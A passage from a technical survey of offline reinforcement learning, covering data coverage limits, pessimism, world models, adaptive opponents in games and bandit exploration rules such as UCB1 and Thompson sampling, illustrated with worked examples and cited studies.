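These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Most of the follow-up tests used four games, and the agents had no safeguard against extrapolation error. Each agent also drew on only the latest million steps of play. Other researchers had obtained strong offline results on Atari from all 200 million steps of a training run, and Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the amount of data explains the difference. In their own tests, a larger store of past play mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. They conjecture that deep Q-learning for control is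 unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless something explicitly restrains it.

### A lock that random data rarely opens

Even a learner that makes no extrapolation errors can lack the data it needs. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider someone who must fix the logging policy before collecting anything, for instance so that the people responsible can approve it. The environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions in each state and horizon $H$. In the worst case, any method that reliably finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best needs on the order of

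$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, even with the best logging policy that anyone could fix in advance. If the learner may choose its actions in the light of earlier results, the number it needs grows only polynomially with $S$, $A$ and $H$.

The proof uses a version of a combination lock. In a lock with 20 steps and two actions at each step, the learner can see its position. The right action moves it forward one step, the wrong one ends the episode, and the lock opens after the twentieth right action. Adding an end state to the 20 positions gives $S=21$, and the exponent is 20. A logging policy that picks actions at random opens the lock once in $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ episodes on average. A learner that remembers its failures fails at most 20 times before opening the lock, because each failure reveals the right action at one more position.

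In 1,000 random episodes, about 500 end at the first step, 250 end at the second, and about one reaches the eleventh position. The log therefore shows roughly the first ten right actions, but about a thousand ways to finish remain possible, and no analysis of the log can narrow them down. The drive with 20 forks in the first section had as many possible routes as the lock has combinations, but each trip gave evidence about all 20 choices, while most attempts at the lock never reach the later positions.

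The twentieth position is not complicated in itself. If a simulator let the learner start anywhere, the learner could test both actions at every position with 40 samples in total. Xiao and colleagues note that sampling state-action pairs directly like this needs only polynomially many samples in general.

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from random rewards. If the payoff after the last step varies, the learner needs on the order of 100 visits to detect a difference of 0.1 in the average payoff, and each visit takes about a million random episodes.

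In the worst case, logging with a policy that favours some actions is harmful. A policy that goes left 90% of the time would open a lock that always requires right once in $10^{20}$ episodes. Xiao and colleagues prove that the uniformly random policy is the best choice when nothing is known about the environment. They also show that starting from a good policy does not help in general, because a policy can earn nearly all of the available reward and still almost never reach the place where the rest is.

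But a person who knows the combination could record the solution in a single episode. The bound applies to logging policies chosen without such knowledge, in the worst environments of a given size. If either the horizon or the number of states is small, random logging is practical. Most useful datasets come from people or programs that knew something about the task.

### Staying near the data, or valuing the unknown low

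The simplest defence against extrapolation error is to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. A learner might consider only actions that make up at least 1% of the choices in a state. This rule excludes the lane at the bridge, so the maximum there is the correct −12. The rule needs data on good actions in the states that the new policy will reach. In a state that never appears in the log, no action qualifies. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) lists such constraints as one of several forms of conservatism, along with imitation, pessimistic value estimates and penalties for uncertainty.

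Pessimism scores an action by its estimated value minus a penalty that grows with the uncertainty. For a single choice between roads, the penalty can be the 95% margin $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/2n}$ from the first section:

| Road | Recorded trips | On time | Margin | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 1,000 | 60% | 4 points | 56% |
| Ring road | 400 | 70% | 7 points | 63% |
| Back lane | 4 | 75% | 68 points | 7% |

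A learner that picks the highest average takes the lane, based on four trips, while a pessimistic learner takes the ring road. The pessimistic learner gives any action with no trips the lowest possible value.

A short argument shows what this achieves. Write $\hat v$ for an estimate, $b$ for its margin and $v$ for the true value, and suppose every true value lies within its margin. If the learner picks the option $p$ with the highest pessimistic estimate, then for any other option $c$

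$$v(p)\ \ge\ \hat v(p)-b(p)\ \ge\ \hat v(c)-b(c)\ \ge\ v(c)-2b(c).$$

The learner's choice is therefore worse than any other option by at most twice that option's margin. This limit is under 9 percentage points for the main road and 136 for the lane. The limit for the lane guarantees nothing, because the difference can't exceed 100 points.

In a sequence of decisions, only the uncertainties along the path of the comparison policy matter. A pessimistic learner therefore needs data that cover one good policy well, and gaps elsewhere do little harm. Zhang and Sinclair (2026), in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs*, call this *partial coverage* and contrast it with the *uniform coverage* of all states and actions that early theory required.

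However, a pessimistic learner passes over actions that are good but poorly recorded. If the lane really does get people home on time 90% of the time, the learner will never find out. Pessimism doesn't make up for missing data either. Xiao and colleagues prove similar upper bounds for a pessimistic method and for one that uses its averages without adjustment, and they expect no major advantage for pessimism in the worst case. They also warn that the promising results on offline benchmarks nearly always come from data collected with a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data contain a good policy and small departures from it, which suits pessimistic methods unusually well, and they consider this way of collecting data unrealistic.

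### Joining the good parts of different trajectories

*Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) uses a maze to show how Q-learning does the stitching described in the first section. One recorded path leads from the start A through E, and another leads through E to the goal D. Copying the most successful paths does not help, because none that began at A reached D. Q-learning first learns from the second path that E is valuable, and then from the first that A leads to E.

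Repeating the update can change which action the learner chooses. Suppose ten recorded trajectories pass through E. One continues to D and earns 10, and the rest earn nothing. At A, the learner can head for E or take a side path that always earns 3. Some methods estimate each action's value by assuming that the recorded behaviour continues afterwards, and improve the policy only once. They value E at 1 and take the side path. Q-learning with the full maximum values E at 10, because the learner can choose the branch to D when it reaches E. Taking the maximum selects errors, but it also lets the learner join pieces of different trajectories, provided that the data cover every step of the joined path and the pieces meet in a state that the learner can recognise as the same.

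The benchmark results that Kumar and colleagues review fit this account. On simulated walking and running tasks, where the data include complete successful runs, imitation methods performed as well as offline reinforcement learning. On maze tasks, which require joining parts of different runs, imitation methods did far worse, except when they also received the goal as an input.

If the data come only from near-experts, a learner has little to gain by combining parts of different attempts, and in the worst case no algorithm can beat plain cloning. Rewards can still help in some tasks. On seven Atari games, a pessimistic form of Q-learning beat cloning on expert data, though only after careful tuning. It did even better when a dataset of the same size included some noisier play, because mistakes provide evidence about which actions to avoid that flawless demonstrations lack.

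### Practising inside a learned model

A learner can also use the log to train a *world model*, which predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. The learner then practises inside the model, where it can try sequences of actions that don't appear in the log. Every recorded transition helps to train the model, even if the behaviour was poor, but the model has to be accurate for the states and actions the new policy reaches.

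A policy trained for high reward tends to exploit the model's errors. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of agents that pass through the walls of a simulated maze because the model wrongly predicts that they can. This is the same problem as in the example of the lane at the bridge, except that the error is in a predicted transition instead of a value. The usual remedy is pessimism, such as a penalty where the model's predictions are uncertain, which limits how far the policy can go beyond the data.

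A learned model can also be repaired by asking people which of two imagined trajectories looks more physically realistic. The method focuses its questions on places where several versions of the model make different predictions. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. But comparisons are a weak substitute for observations. To learn a model from scratch, the plain version of the method needed about a million comparisons to match roughly 1,000 observed transitions, even when a program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers. A learner that receives such answers is also no longer relying on the fixed dataset alone, since people's knowledge of physics comes from elsewhere.

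The strongest result for world models and fixed data so far may be Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. An agent has to collect materials and craft a series of better and better tools before it can mine a diamond. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The data were 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and training had three stages:

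1. Train a world model to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. Add a policy that imitates the players on 20 tasks, and a component that predicts the reward for completing each task.
3. Start from recorded scenes, let the policy act inside the world model, and make actions more likely if they turn out better than expected. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitator from stage 2.

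Half of the sequences in the second stage showed someone completing a task. Hafner and colleagues trained the imitator on these sequences but did not train the world model on them at that stage, because a model trained on selected successes would predict success too often.

They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the model also improved on Dreamer 4's own imitator from stage 2. The gains were larger for harder items, and the agent reached them faster. So on a very long task, reinforcement learning from recordings alone produced a better policy than copying them.

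A separate test shows how far such a model can generalise. Minecraft has two extra regions, the Nether and the End, which look very different from its ordinary world. The researchers trained a model on video from all three but supplied the players' actions only for the ordinary world. In the extra regions, its predictions closed 76–80% of the gap between a model trained without actions and one trained with all of them. A model that had seen no video of the Nether did poorly there. The model needed video of a region, but it could apply much of what it had learned about the effects of actions in the ordinary world.

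The result shows less than it might seem to, because the data covered the task well. The recordings contained completed examples of the tasks, and during the tests a fixed sequence of prompts led the agent through the intermediate steps. Even with this help, the agent found diamonds in only about seven episodes. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds by playing, with no human data, and every agent in that experiment found them within 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 could skip this search because human players had in effect already done it.

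### A fixed dataset as a starting point

The researchers measured Dreamer 4's success rate by letting it play. Evaluating a new policy without running it is a general difficulty in offline learning, since held-out data contains the results of the logged actions, not of the actions the new policy would choose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that estimates from the log alone often have high variance or bias, and that finding a policy's true value usually takes interaction. Many projects therefore train a first policy on the dataset and continue learning online. The textbook adds that this approach doesn't remove safety requirements, which apply as soon as the policy starts to collect data.

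*Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) tested whether value estimates learned from the dataset speed up the online stage. It used six simulated robot tasks, such as lifting a block and fitting a tool onto a peg. All runs began with a policy that imitated demonstrations. Some also began with value estimates learned from the same data, and others began with random ones. The pretrained estimates brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks they slowed learning.

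They explain that an action's value depends on what happens afterwards. The pretrained estimates describe how well an action turns out if the imitating policy carries on, whereas online learning requires estimates for the improved policy. Even with an imitator that succeeded almost every time, the two sets of estimates ranked actions somewhat differently. Three attempts to close the gap with the fixed data alone did not improve final performance. The demonstrations also gave the learner very little evidence about alternatives, because on three of the tasks they were all successes and on some tasks there were only ten.

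Varied experience did help. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same demonstrations, let each of them act, and used the pooled trajectories to initialize the value estimates. Performance was 26% higher on average than with pretraining on the fixed data. With the number of trajectories held constant, results generally improved as more policies contributed, so variety mattered as well as quantity. The study was small, with three random seeds per setting, but like the tandem experiments, it found that a policy's own narrow data are a poor basis for judging the actions it seldom takes.

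*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to allocate a limited number of online trials among several policies trained offline. The goal is to give the trials to the policies that will be best after further training, which may not be the ones that perform best at first.

Conservative training can make the online stage harder. If a policy gives an action a probability of 0.0001, the learner will visit the state about 10,000 times before trying it once. Ni and colleagues argue that a policy that will keep learning should keep some chance of trying uncertain but promising actions, remember what has happened since it began to act, and correct itself. One way to do this is to train it for all the environments that fit the data. In the two worlds from the first section, such a policy would take the lane a few times and then settle on whichever road had given better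 results. The case for caution is stronger for a policy that nobody will update and that cannot adjust while it acts.

The dataset may also come from a slightly different environment, as when a shop uses sales of old products to plan stocks of a new one. Zhang and Sinclair propose an algorithm that estimates how the new environment works in two ways, from online data alone and from both sources together, and uses whichever estimate is more reliable. They analyse its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with the best policy while it learns. The bound on regret is never worse than the one for learning purely online, and it is lower when the old data have enough coverage and the two environments are similar enough. When coverage is poor, the mismatch that the method can tolerate shrinks in proportion to the coverage. In their setting, pessimism about the old data also worked less well than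 estimating as precisely as possible, since the best policies in the two environments can differ. The algorithm must know in advance a limit on how far the environments differ, and a learner has no such limit if an opponent can change its behaviour in response to what the learner does.

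## Why an adaptive opponent can beat a learner with a fixed dataset

An *adaptive opponent* chooses its behaviour based on the learner's policy or past moves, so it can look for the situations that the learner handles worst and bring them about. A road, by contrast, does not get longer because one commuter has learned to prefer it. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, mentions examples outside games: self-driving cars among drivers who adjust to them, trading programs in markets that respond to their trades, and defences against hackers who probe for weak points.

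Let $b$ be the opponent's behaviour and $\ell(\pi,b)$ the learner's expected loss when it follows policy $\pi$ against $b$. If $D$ is the distribution of opponents in the log, the average loss and the worst-case loss are

$$L_{\text{average}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{b\sim D}\big[\ell(\pi,b)\big],\qquad L_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\max_b\,\ell(\pi,b).$$

The maximum describes an opponent who picks $b$ after seeing $\pi$. Suppose the learner loses 100 in a situation that occurs in one case in 1,000. That situation adds only 0.1 to the average loss, but an opponent who can always produce it makes the learner lose 100 every time. A larger log improves the estimate of the average but does not change the maximum.

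### Rock, paper, scissors

A learner has a log of rock-paper-scissors rounds in which its opponents played rock 60% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 20%. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Always playing paper would win 60% of these rounds and lose 20%, for an average score of 0.4. Always playing rock would average 0, and always playing scissors −0.4. Paper is therefore the best policy for this log, and held-out rounds from the same opponents would confirm it. But if an opponent notices that the learner always plays paper and switches to scissors, the learner loses every round. It keeps losing because its policy is fixed, whereas further updates would soon lead it to stop playing paper.

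Choosing each move with probability 1/3 earns 0 on average against any opponent, even one who knows the policy, as long as that opponent cannot see the next draw. But it gives up the 0.4 a round that always playing paper would have earned against the old opponents. One compromise is to play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which earns about 0.27 a round against the old opponents and loses at most 0.33 a round on average against anyone.

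### Two games with the same log

In rock-paper-scissors, the learner knows the payoff of each pair of moves. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) consider a learner that must also learn the payoffs from the log. In a *zero-sum* game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner must find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

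The proof uses two small games in which both players move at the same time. Each number is the amount the second player pays the first, so the first player wants it high and the second wants it low.

| Game 1 | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.75 |

| Game 2 | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0.75 |

The log contains arbitrarily many rounds of $(a_1,b_1)$, $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_2)$, but none of $(a_2,b_1)$. The two games agree on all three recorded pairs, so the log is the same in both.

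In Game 1 the equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, where the first player receives 0.25 from the second. If the first player switched to $a_2$, it would receive 0, and if the second player switched to $b_2$, it would lose 0.5. In Game 2 the equilibrium is $(a_2,b_2)$, where the first player receives 0.75. Switching to $a_1$ would cut the first player's payoff to 0.5, and switching to $b_1$ would raise the second player's loss to 1. Neither game has another equilibrium, because in each game one player has an action that is better for it whatever the other does. In Game 1, $b_1$ always gives the second player a smaller loss, and the first player's best reply is $a_1$. In Game 2, $a_2$ always gives the first player a higher payoff, and the second player's best reply is $b_2$.

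Cui and Du use the *duality gap* to measure how far a proposed pair of strategies is from equilibrium. The gap is the most the first player could earn against the second player's proposed strategy, minus the least the first player could earn by playing their own proposed strategy. An equilibrium has a gap of zero. Suppose an algorithm proposes $a_2$ with probability $p$ and $b_2$ with probability $q$.

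- In Game 1, the first player could earn $0.25+0.25q$ by playing $a_1$, and the second could hold it to $0.25(1-p)$ by playing $b_1$. The gap is at least $0.25(p+q)$.
- In Game 2, the first player could earn $1-0.25q$ by playing $a_2$, and the second could hold it to $0.5+0.25p$ by playing $b_2$. The gap is at least $0.5-0.25(p+q)$.

These two lower limits add up to 0.5 for every $p$ and $q$, so the gap is at least 0.25 in one of the games. No algorithm can guarantee better than a 0.25-approximate equilibrium, however much data of this kind it has. Tossing a fair coin for each player gives a gap of exactly 0.25 in both games.

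### Why the log must contain one-sided deviations

The log contains the equilibrium pair in both games, but the learner cannot tell which recorded pair it is. For a single decision-maker, data that cover one good policy are enough for a pessimistic learner to do about as well as that policy. In a game, the value of $a_2$ is its payoff against the opponent's best reply, which the learner cannot work out without knowing the payoff of $(a_2,b_1)$. A pessimistic first player assumes that this payoff is 0 and plays $a_1$. This is the right choice in Game 1, but in Game 2 it guarantees only 0.25, while $a_2$ would have guaranteed 0.75.

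Cui and Du show that the data must cover every *one-sided deviation* from an equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other plays anything. They call this requirement *unilateral concentration*. The pair $(a_2,b_1)$ is a one-sided deviation from both equilibria. Its payoff is what the first player would receive by leaving $(a_1,b_1)$ and what the second would lose by leaving $(a_2,b_2)$.

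How much data this takes depends on the equilibrium. If each player has ten actions and uses only one of them at equilibrium, the log must cover one row and one column of the payoff table, or 19 of the 100 action pairs. In rock-paper-scissors, both players use all three moves at equilibrium, so the log must cover all nine pairs.

With one-sided coverage, Cui and Du's algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium whose gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes, so four times as much data roughly halves the gap. The condition is also necessary, because without coverage of even one deviation, there is some game that no algorithm can solve, though other games may still be solvable with less coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the same condition is necessary and sufficient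 in games where the players' interests conflict only partly.

Nobody can check this condition without knowing the equilibrium, which is what the learner is trying to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this circularity by requiring the data to cover one-sided deviations from a reference policy that the learner already knows. But the method changes the game by penalizing each player, with weight $1/\eta$, for moving away from the reference policy, and the algorithm finds an equilibrium of this penalized game. The error bound contains the factor $e^{\eta m}$ for $m$ players. With two players this is about 7 at $\eta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\eta=5$, so the guarantee weakens rapidly as the penalty shrinks and the game gets closer to the original.

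### Opponents who retaliate

When the same players meet repeatedly, an opponent can also react to what the learner did earlier. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In any single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. But suppose the opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, a learner that always defects scores 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds, for a total of 104, while a learner that always cooperates scores 300.

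There are two ways to measure what the defector lost. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's actions so far because the opponent reacts to them. *Ordinary regret*, usually called external regret, is

$$R=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),$$

and *policy regret* is

$$P=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a,\dots,a)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

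Ordinary regret compares what the learner earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same opponent moves. Policy regret also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted if the learner had played a single action from the start.

| Learner's behaviour | Total reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

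The defector has no regret by the ordinary measure, because its opponent defected in 99 rounds and defection is the best reply to defection. De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, use this opponent to show that algorithms designed to minimise ordinary regret learn to defect for ever. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that the ordinary benchmark relies on an impossible situation, in which the opponent reacts to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another.

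A log in which the learner always defects has the same weakness as the log of trips by the main road. Against this learner, tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times, and so does an opponent that cooperates once and then defects whatever happens. To tell them apart, the learner has to cooperate and see what the opponent does next. It loses one point by doing this if the opponent defects regardless.

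Against some opponents, any play with low policy regret has high ordinary regret, and the reverse. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct an opponent that gives the learner a reward of 1/2 if it repeats the action it took in both of the last two rounds, 1 if it switches after taking the same action in both, and 0 if those two actions differed. The best plan is never to switch, yet in every round switching appears to double the reward. The conflict disappears if both players follow learning algorithms that keep ordinary regret low and change their behaviour only gradually. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet these conditions, because a single defection is enough to change its next move from cooperation to defection.

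### When learning against an adaptive opponent is possible

Some opponents defeat every learner, even one that is free to experiment. In the example from the 2012 paper, the learner has two actions, so it plays one of them first with probability at least 1/2. The opponent chooses in advance to punish that action. If the learner starts with it, the learner loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. Over a million rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least about 500,000, while always playing the other action would have led to no loss. Its ordinary regret is zero, because after the first move both actions lead to the same loss. The learner may soon realise what went wrong, but no action leads out of this *trap*, a state with permanently lower reward.

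If the opponent remembers only the last $m$ actions, an old mistake stops affecting its behaviour after $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues therefore have the learner repeat each action for a whole batch of rounds and judge the action by its average result. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch are affected by actions from earlier batches. Longer batches reduce the share of affected rounds but leave time for fewer batches. With the best batch length, policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. For two actions, an opponent who remembers one move, and a million rounds, the batches are about 47 rounds long, and the main term of the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 a round, when losses lie between 0 and 1.

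De Farias and Megiddo had earlier proposed a similar remedy, which follows each candidate strategy for longer and longer periods and counts only the reward that strategy actually earns. Their algorithm can lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it needs a *flexible* opponent, against whom each strategy's long-run average reward does not depend on what happened before.

Learning gets harder in a *Markov game*, where the players' actions also change the state, as in most board games. Nguyen-Tang and Arora, in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, analyse opponents who respond to the learner's whole policy:

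| What the opponent may do | What this means for policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remember all the learner's past policies | It can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever the learner does |
| Forget old policies, but change its way of responding over time | The learner may need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon |
| Forget old policies and respond by one fixed rule | The learner may have to try nearly every policy |
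| As in the row above, and respond alike wherever the learner's policies agree | It can grow only like $\sqrt T$ |

In the third row, learning is impractical in all but tiny games. A game with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps has $2^{50}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{15}$. The opponent may respond to two nearly identical policies in completely different ways, so the result for one is no evidence about the other. In the last row, the opponent's response in a given state and step changes only if the learner's behaviour there changes. The learner can therefore apply what it saw under one policy to many others, much as the commuter's branch averages applied to routes that nobody had driven.

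When neither player sees the full state, Arora's 2026 paper gets the same $\sqrt T$ growth and shows that it cannot be improved in general. The result requires that the opponent respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy and that the learner's observations eventually show how the game works. The algorithm keeps each policy until the data contradict the model behind it. Like every method in this part of the theory, it depends on seeing how the opponent responds to the policies it tries.

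### Playing safe when the rules are known

A learner that knows the rules of a two-player zero-sum game can do without all this. It can compute a *safe strategy*, which maximises its worst-case reward, with no data on its opponents. The uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors is one. In Cui and Du's example, the rules would include the payoff of $(a_2,b_1)$, and the problem would vanish. In such games the safe strategy is also an equilibrium strategy, so it guarantees the equilibrium value $V^\star$:

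$$V(\mu^\star,\nu)\ \ge\ V^\star\quad\text{for every opponent strategy }\nu,$$

where $\mu^\star$ is the learner's equilibrium strategy. This is a serious objection to the claim that a learner must experiment in order to cope with new opponents. It requires an accurate simulator or a full set of rules, and a game small enough to solve. For large games, programs only approximate the equilibrium, and an opponent may find the holes in the approximation, as the attacks on Go programs described later did.

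A learner that plays safe also wins less than it could against weak opponents. Wu, Tang and colleagues measure this in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games* with a race in a maze, where the learner knows the maze and has a fixed log of one opponent's behaviour. The first player to reach an exit wins that exit's value in points from the other. The learner's exits are worth 1, 16 and 256 points, the opponent's are worth 4 and 64, and the more valuable exits are further away.

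In one version, the log records the opponent only in races where the learner heads for the exit worth 256, and the opponent always goes for the exit worth 64. A clone of the opponent trained on this log goes for 64 in every race, so a learner trained against the clone heads for 16 and wins. But the real opponent watches the learner. When it sees the learner heading for 16, it goes for the exit worth 4 and gets there first, so the learner scores −4 in the test after scoring 16 in training. A safe learner takes the exit worth 1. In another version, the opponent really does go for 64 every time, and the log also includes races in which the learner headed for 16. The safe learner still earns only 1 in this version, although it could have earned 16.

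Wu and colleagues propose to maximise the worst case over only those opponents that fit the log,

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\in C_D}\ J(\pi,\mu),$$

where $J$ is the learner's expected total reward and $C_D$ is the set of opponent policies that agree with the recorded behaviour. Their method earns 1 in the first maze and 16 in the second. In a simulated football exercise with three attackers, where the learner controlled the defenders, it won 61% of games on average over five opponents. A learner trained against a clone won 40%, and one trained by self-play to play safe won 30%. The method assumes that the opponent keeps the strategy it had when the log was made. An opponent who changes strategy afterwards, like the rock player who switches to scissors, may fall outside $C_D$, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

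### Does equilibrium play need novel responses?

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner playing the equilibrium strategy doesn't have to notice when its opponent does something new, because its mix of moves is safe whatever the opponent does. But in a game with many steps, an equilibrium strategy has to include a good action for every state the opponent can lead the learner into. Someone has to work out those actions, and a record of games between two equilibrium players may not contain them, because neither player made the unusual moves that lead to those states.

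Cloning equilibrium players can therefore fail badly. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies *exploitability*, which measures how far a learned strategy is from equilibrium by how much players could gain by deviating. It proves that in general Markov games, no bound on exploitability shrinks to zero along with the usual measures of imitation error, even if the demonstrators play an equilibrium. Cloning does work if the expert's strategy is dominant, meaning it is best whatever the other player does. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) shows that an imitator that cannot interact needs data that cover deviations, even if it knows how every action changes the state.

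*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) uses small grid games to compare copying an expert's recorded play with querying the expert. Players trained to copy the expert's data were more exploitable when that data covered fewer states. Two methods that could query the expert became less exploitable as they made more queries, however narrow the original data were.

The guarantee also applies only to two players whose interests are directly opposed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is the safe strategy because it earns at least 1 a round against anyone. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium. But against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns 104, while cooperating would earn 300.

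### Training on varied opponents

A learner may also cope with a new opponent because it has met many different ones. Suppose its log of rock-paper-scissors includes some players who favour rock, some paper and some scissors. It can learn a policy with memory that uses the first rounds of a match to recognise the opponent's type and then plays the best reply. Even if nobody in the log played rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, paper still earns an average of 0.25 a round against a new opponent who does.

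A learner trained against a population of opponents relies on new opponents coming from roughly the same population. This assumes a fixed distribution again, but over whole opponents instead of single moves, and it gives up the worst-case guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who understands the learner's policy can play rock until the learner settles on paper and then switch to scissors. Wu and colleagues note that methods for playing against completely unknown opponents depend heavily on a diverse and representative training population, which is itself difficult to build.

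Variety also helps when the learner does not know the payoffs, because careless or eccentric players try replies that good players avoid. In Cui and Du's example, one recorded round of $a_2$ against $b_1$ would have distinguished the two games.

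## How exploration algorithms decide what to try

A learner that can act can get missing evidence by trying the action itself instead of waiting for a careless opponent to supply it. But it usually has many untried actions and limited time, and each trial of a poor action loses reward. Exploration algorithms are rules for deciding which actions to try and how often.

The simplest setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines. Each option has an unknown average reward, and choosing it does not affect what happens later. A commuter who picks one of several roads every evening faces a bandit problem if tonight's choice does not affect tomorrow's traffic.

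### Three rules for a single choice

A *greedy* learner always chooses the option it currently estimates to be best. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* how such a learner can get stuck. Suppose three options succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the learner starts by expecting 50% from each. If it tries the 70% option first and succeeds twice, it tries that option again. Further trials bring its estimate for that option close to 70%, still above the 50% it expects from the other two, so it may never try them.

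*Epsilon-greedy* adds random trials:

1. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, take the option with the highest average so far.
2. Otherwise, pick one of all the options at random.
3. Record the reward and update that option's average.

*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced *UCB1* for rewards between 0 and 1. The algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, and "UCB" stands for "upper confidence bound".

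1. Try every option once.
2. After $t$ trials in all, score each option $i$ by $\bar x_i+\sqrt{2\ln t/n_i}$, where $\bar x_i$ is its average reward and $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it.
3. Take the option with the highest score, record the reward and score again.

Suppose option A has averaged 0.60 over 100 trials and option B has averaged 0.50 over 5, so $t=105$. A's bonus is $\sqrt{9.31/100}\approx0.31$ and B's is $\sqrt{9.31/5}\approx1.36$. The scores are about 0.91 and 1.86, so the learner tries B. If B's average stayed at 0.50, the learner would try B 53 times in a row before going back to A. Because the logarithm keeps growing, though slowly, so does the bonus of a neglected option, and UCB1 never abandons an option for good.

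*Thompson sampling*, from Thompson's 1933 paper, replaces the bonus with a random draw. For rewards of 0 or 1 it works as follows:

1. For each option, keep a probability distribution over its success rate. If all rates are equally likely at the start, then $s$ successes and $f$ failures give a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$.
2. Draw one success rate from each distribution.
3. Take the option with the highest draw and update its distribution.

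The learner therefore takes each option with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three options that have succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, 400 of 1,000, and 2 of 5. The rules choose very differently on the next trial:

| Rule | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 2 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
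| UCB1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |

The option with 400 successes is almost certainly worse than the one with 600, so trying it again wastes a trial. But epsilon-greedy tries it as often as the option with only five trials, whose success rate could well be above 60%.

### How much reward the trials cost

The usual measure of this cost is regret against always taking the best option. If $\mu^\star$ is the best option's average reward, $\Delta_i$ is the gap between it and option $i$'s average, and $n_i(T)$ is the number of times the learner takes option $i$ in $T$ rounds, then

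$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[n_i(T)].$$

If two options succeed 60% and 50% of the time, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ picks the worse one in at least 5% of rounds, because half of its random trials go there. Each of those rounds loses 0.1 successes on average, so the expected loss is at least 5,000 successes over a million rounds and 10,000 over two million.

For UCB1, Auer and colleagues prove that

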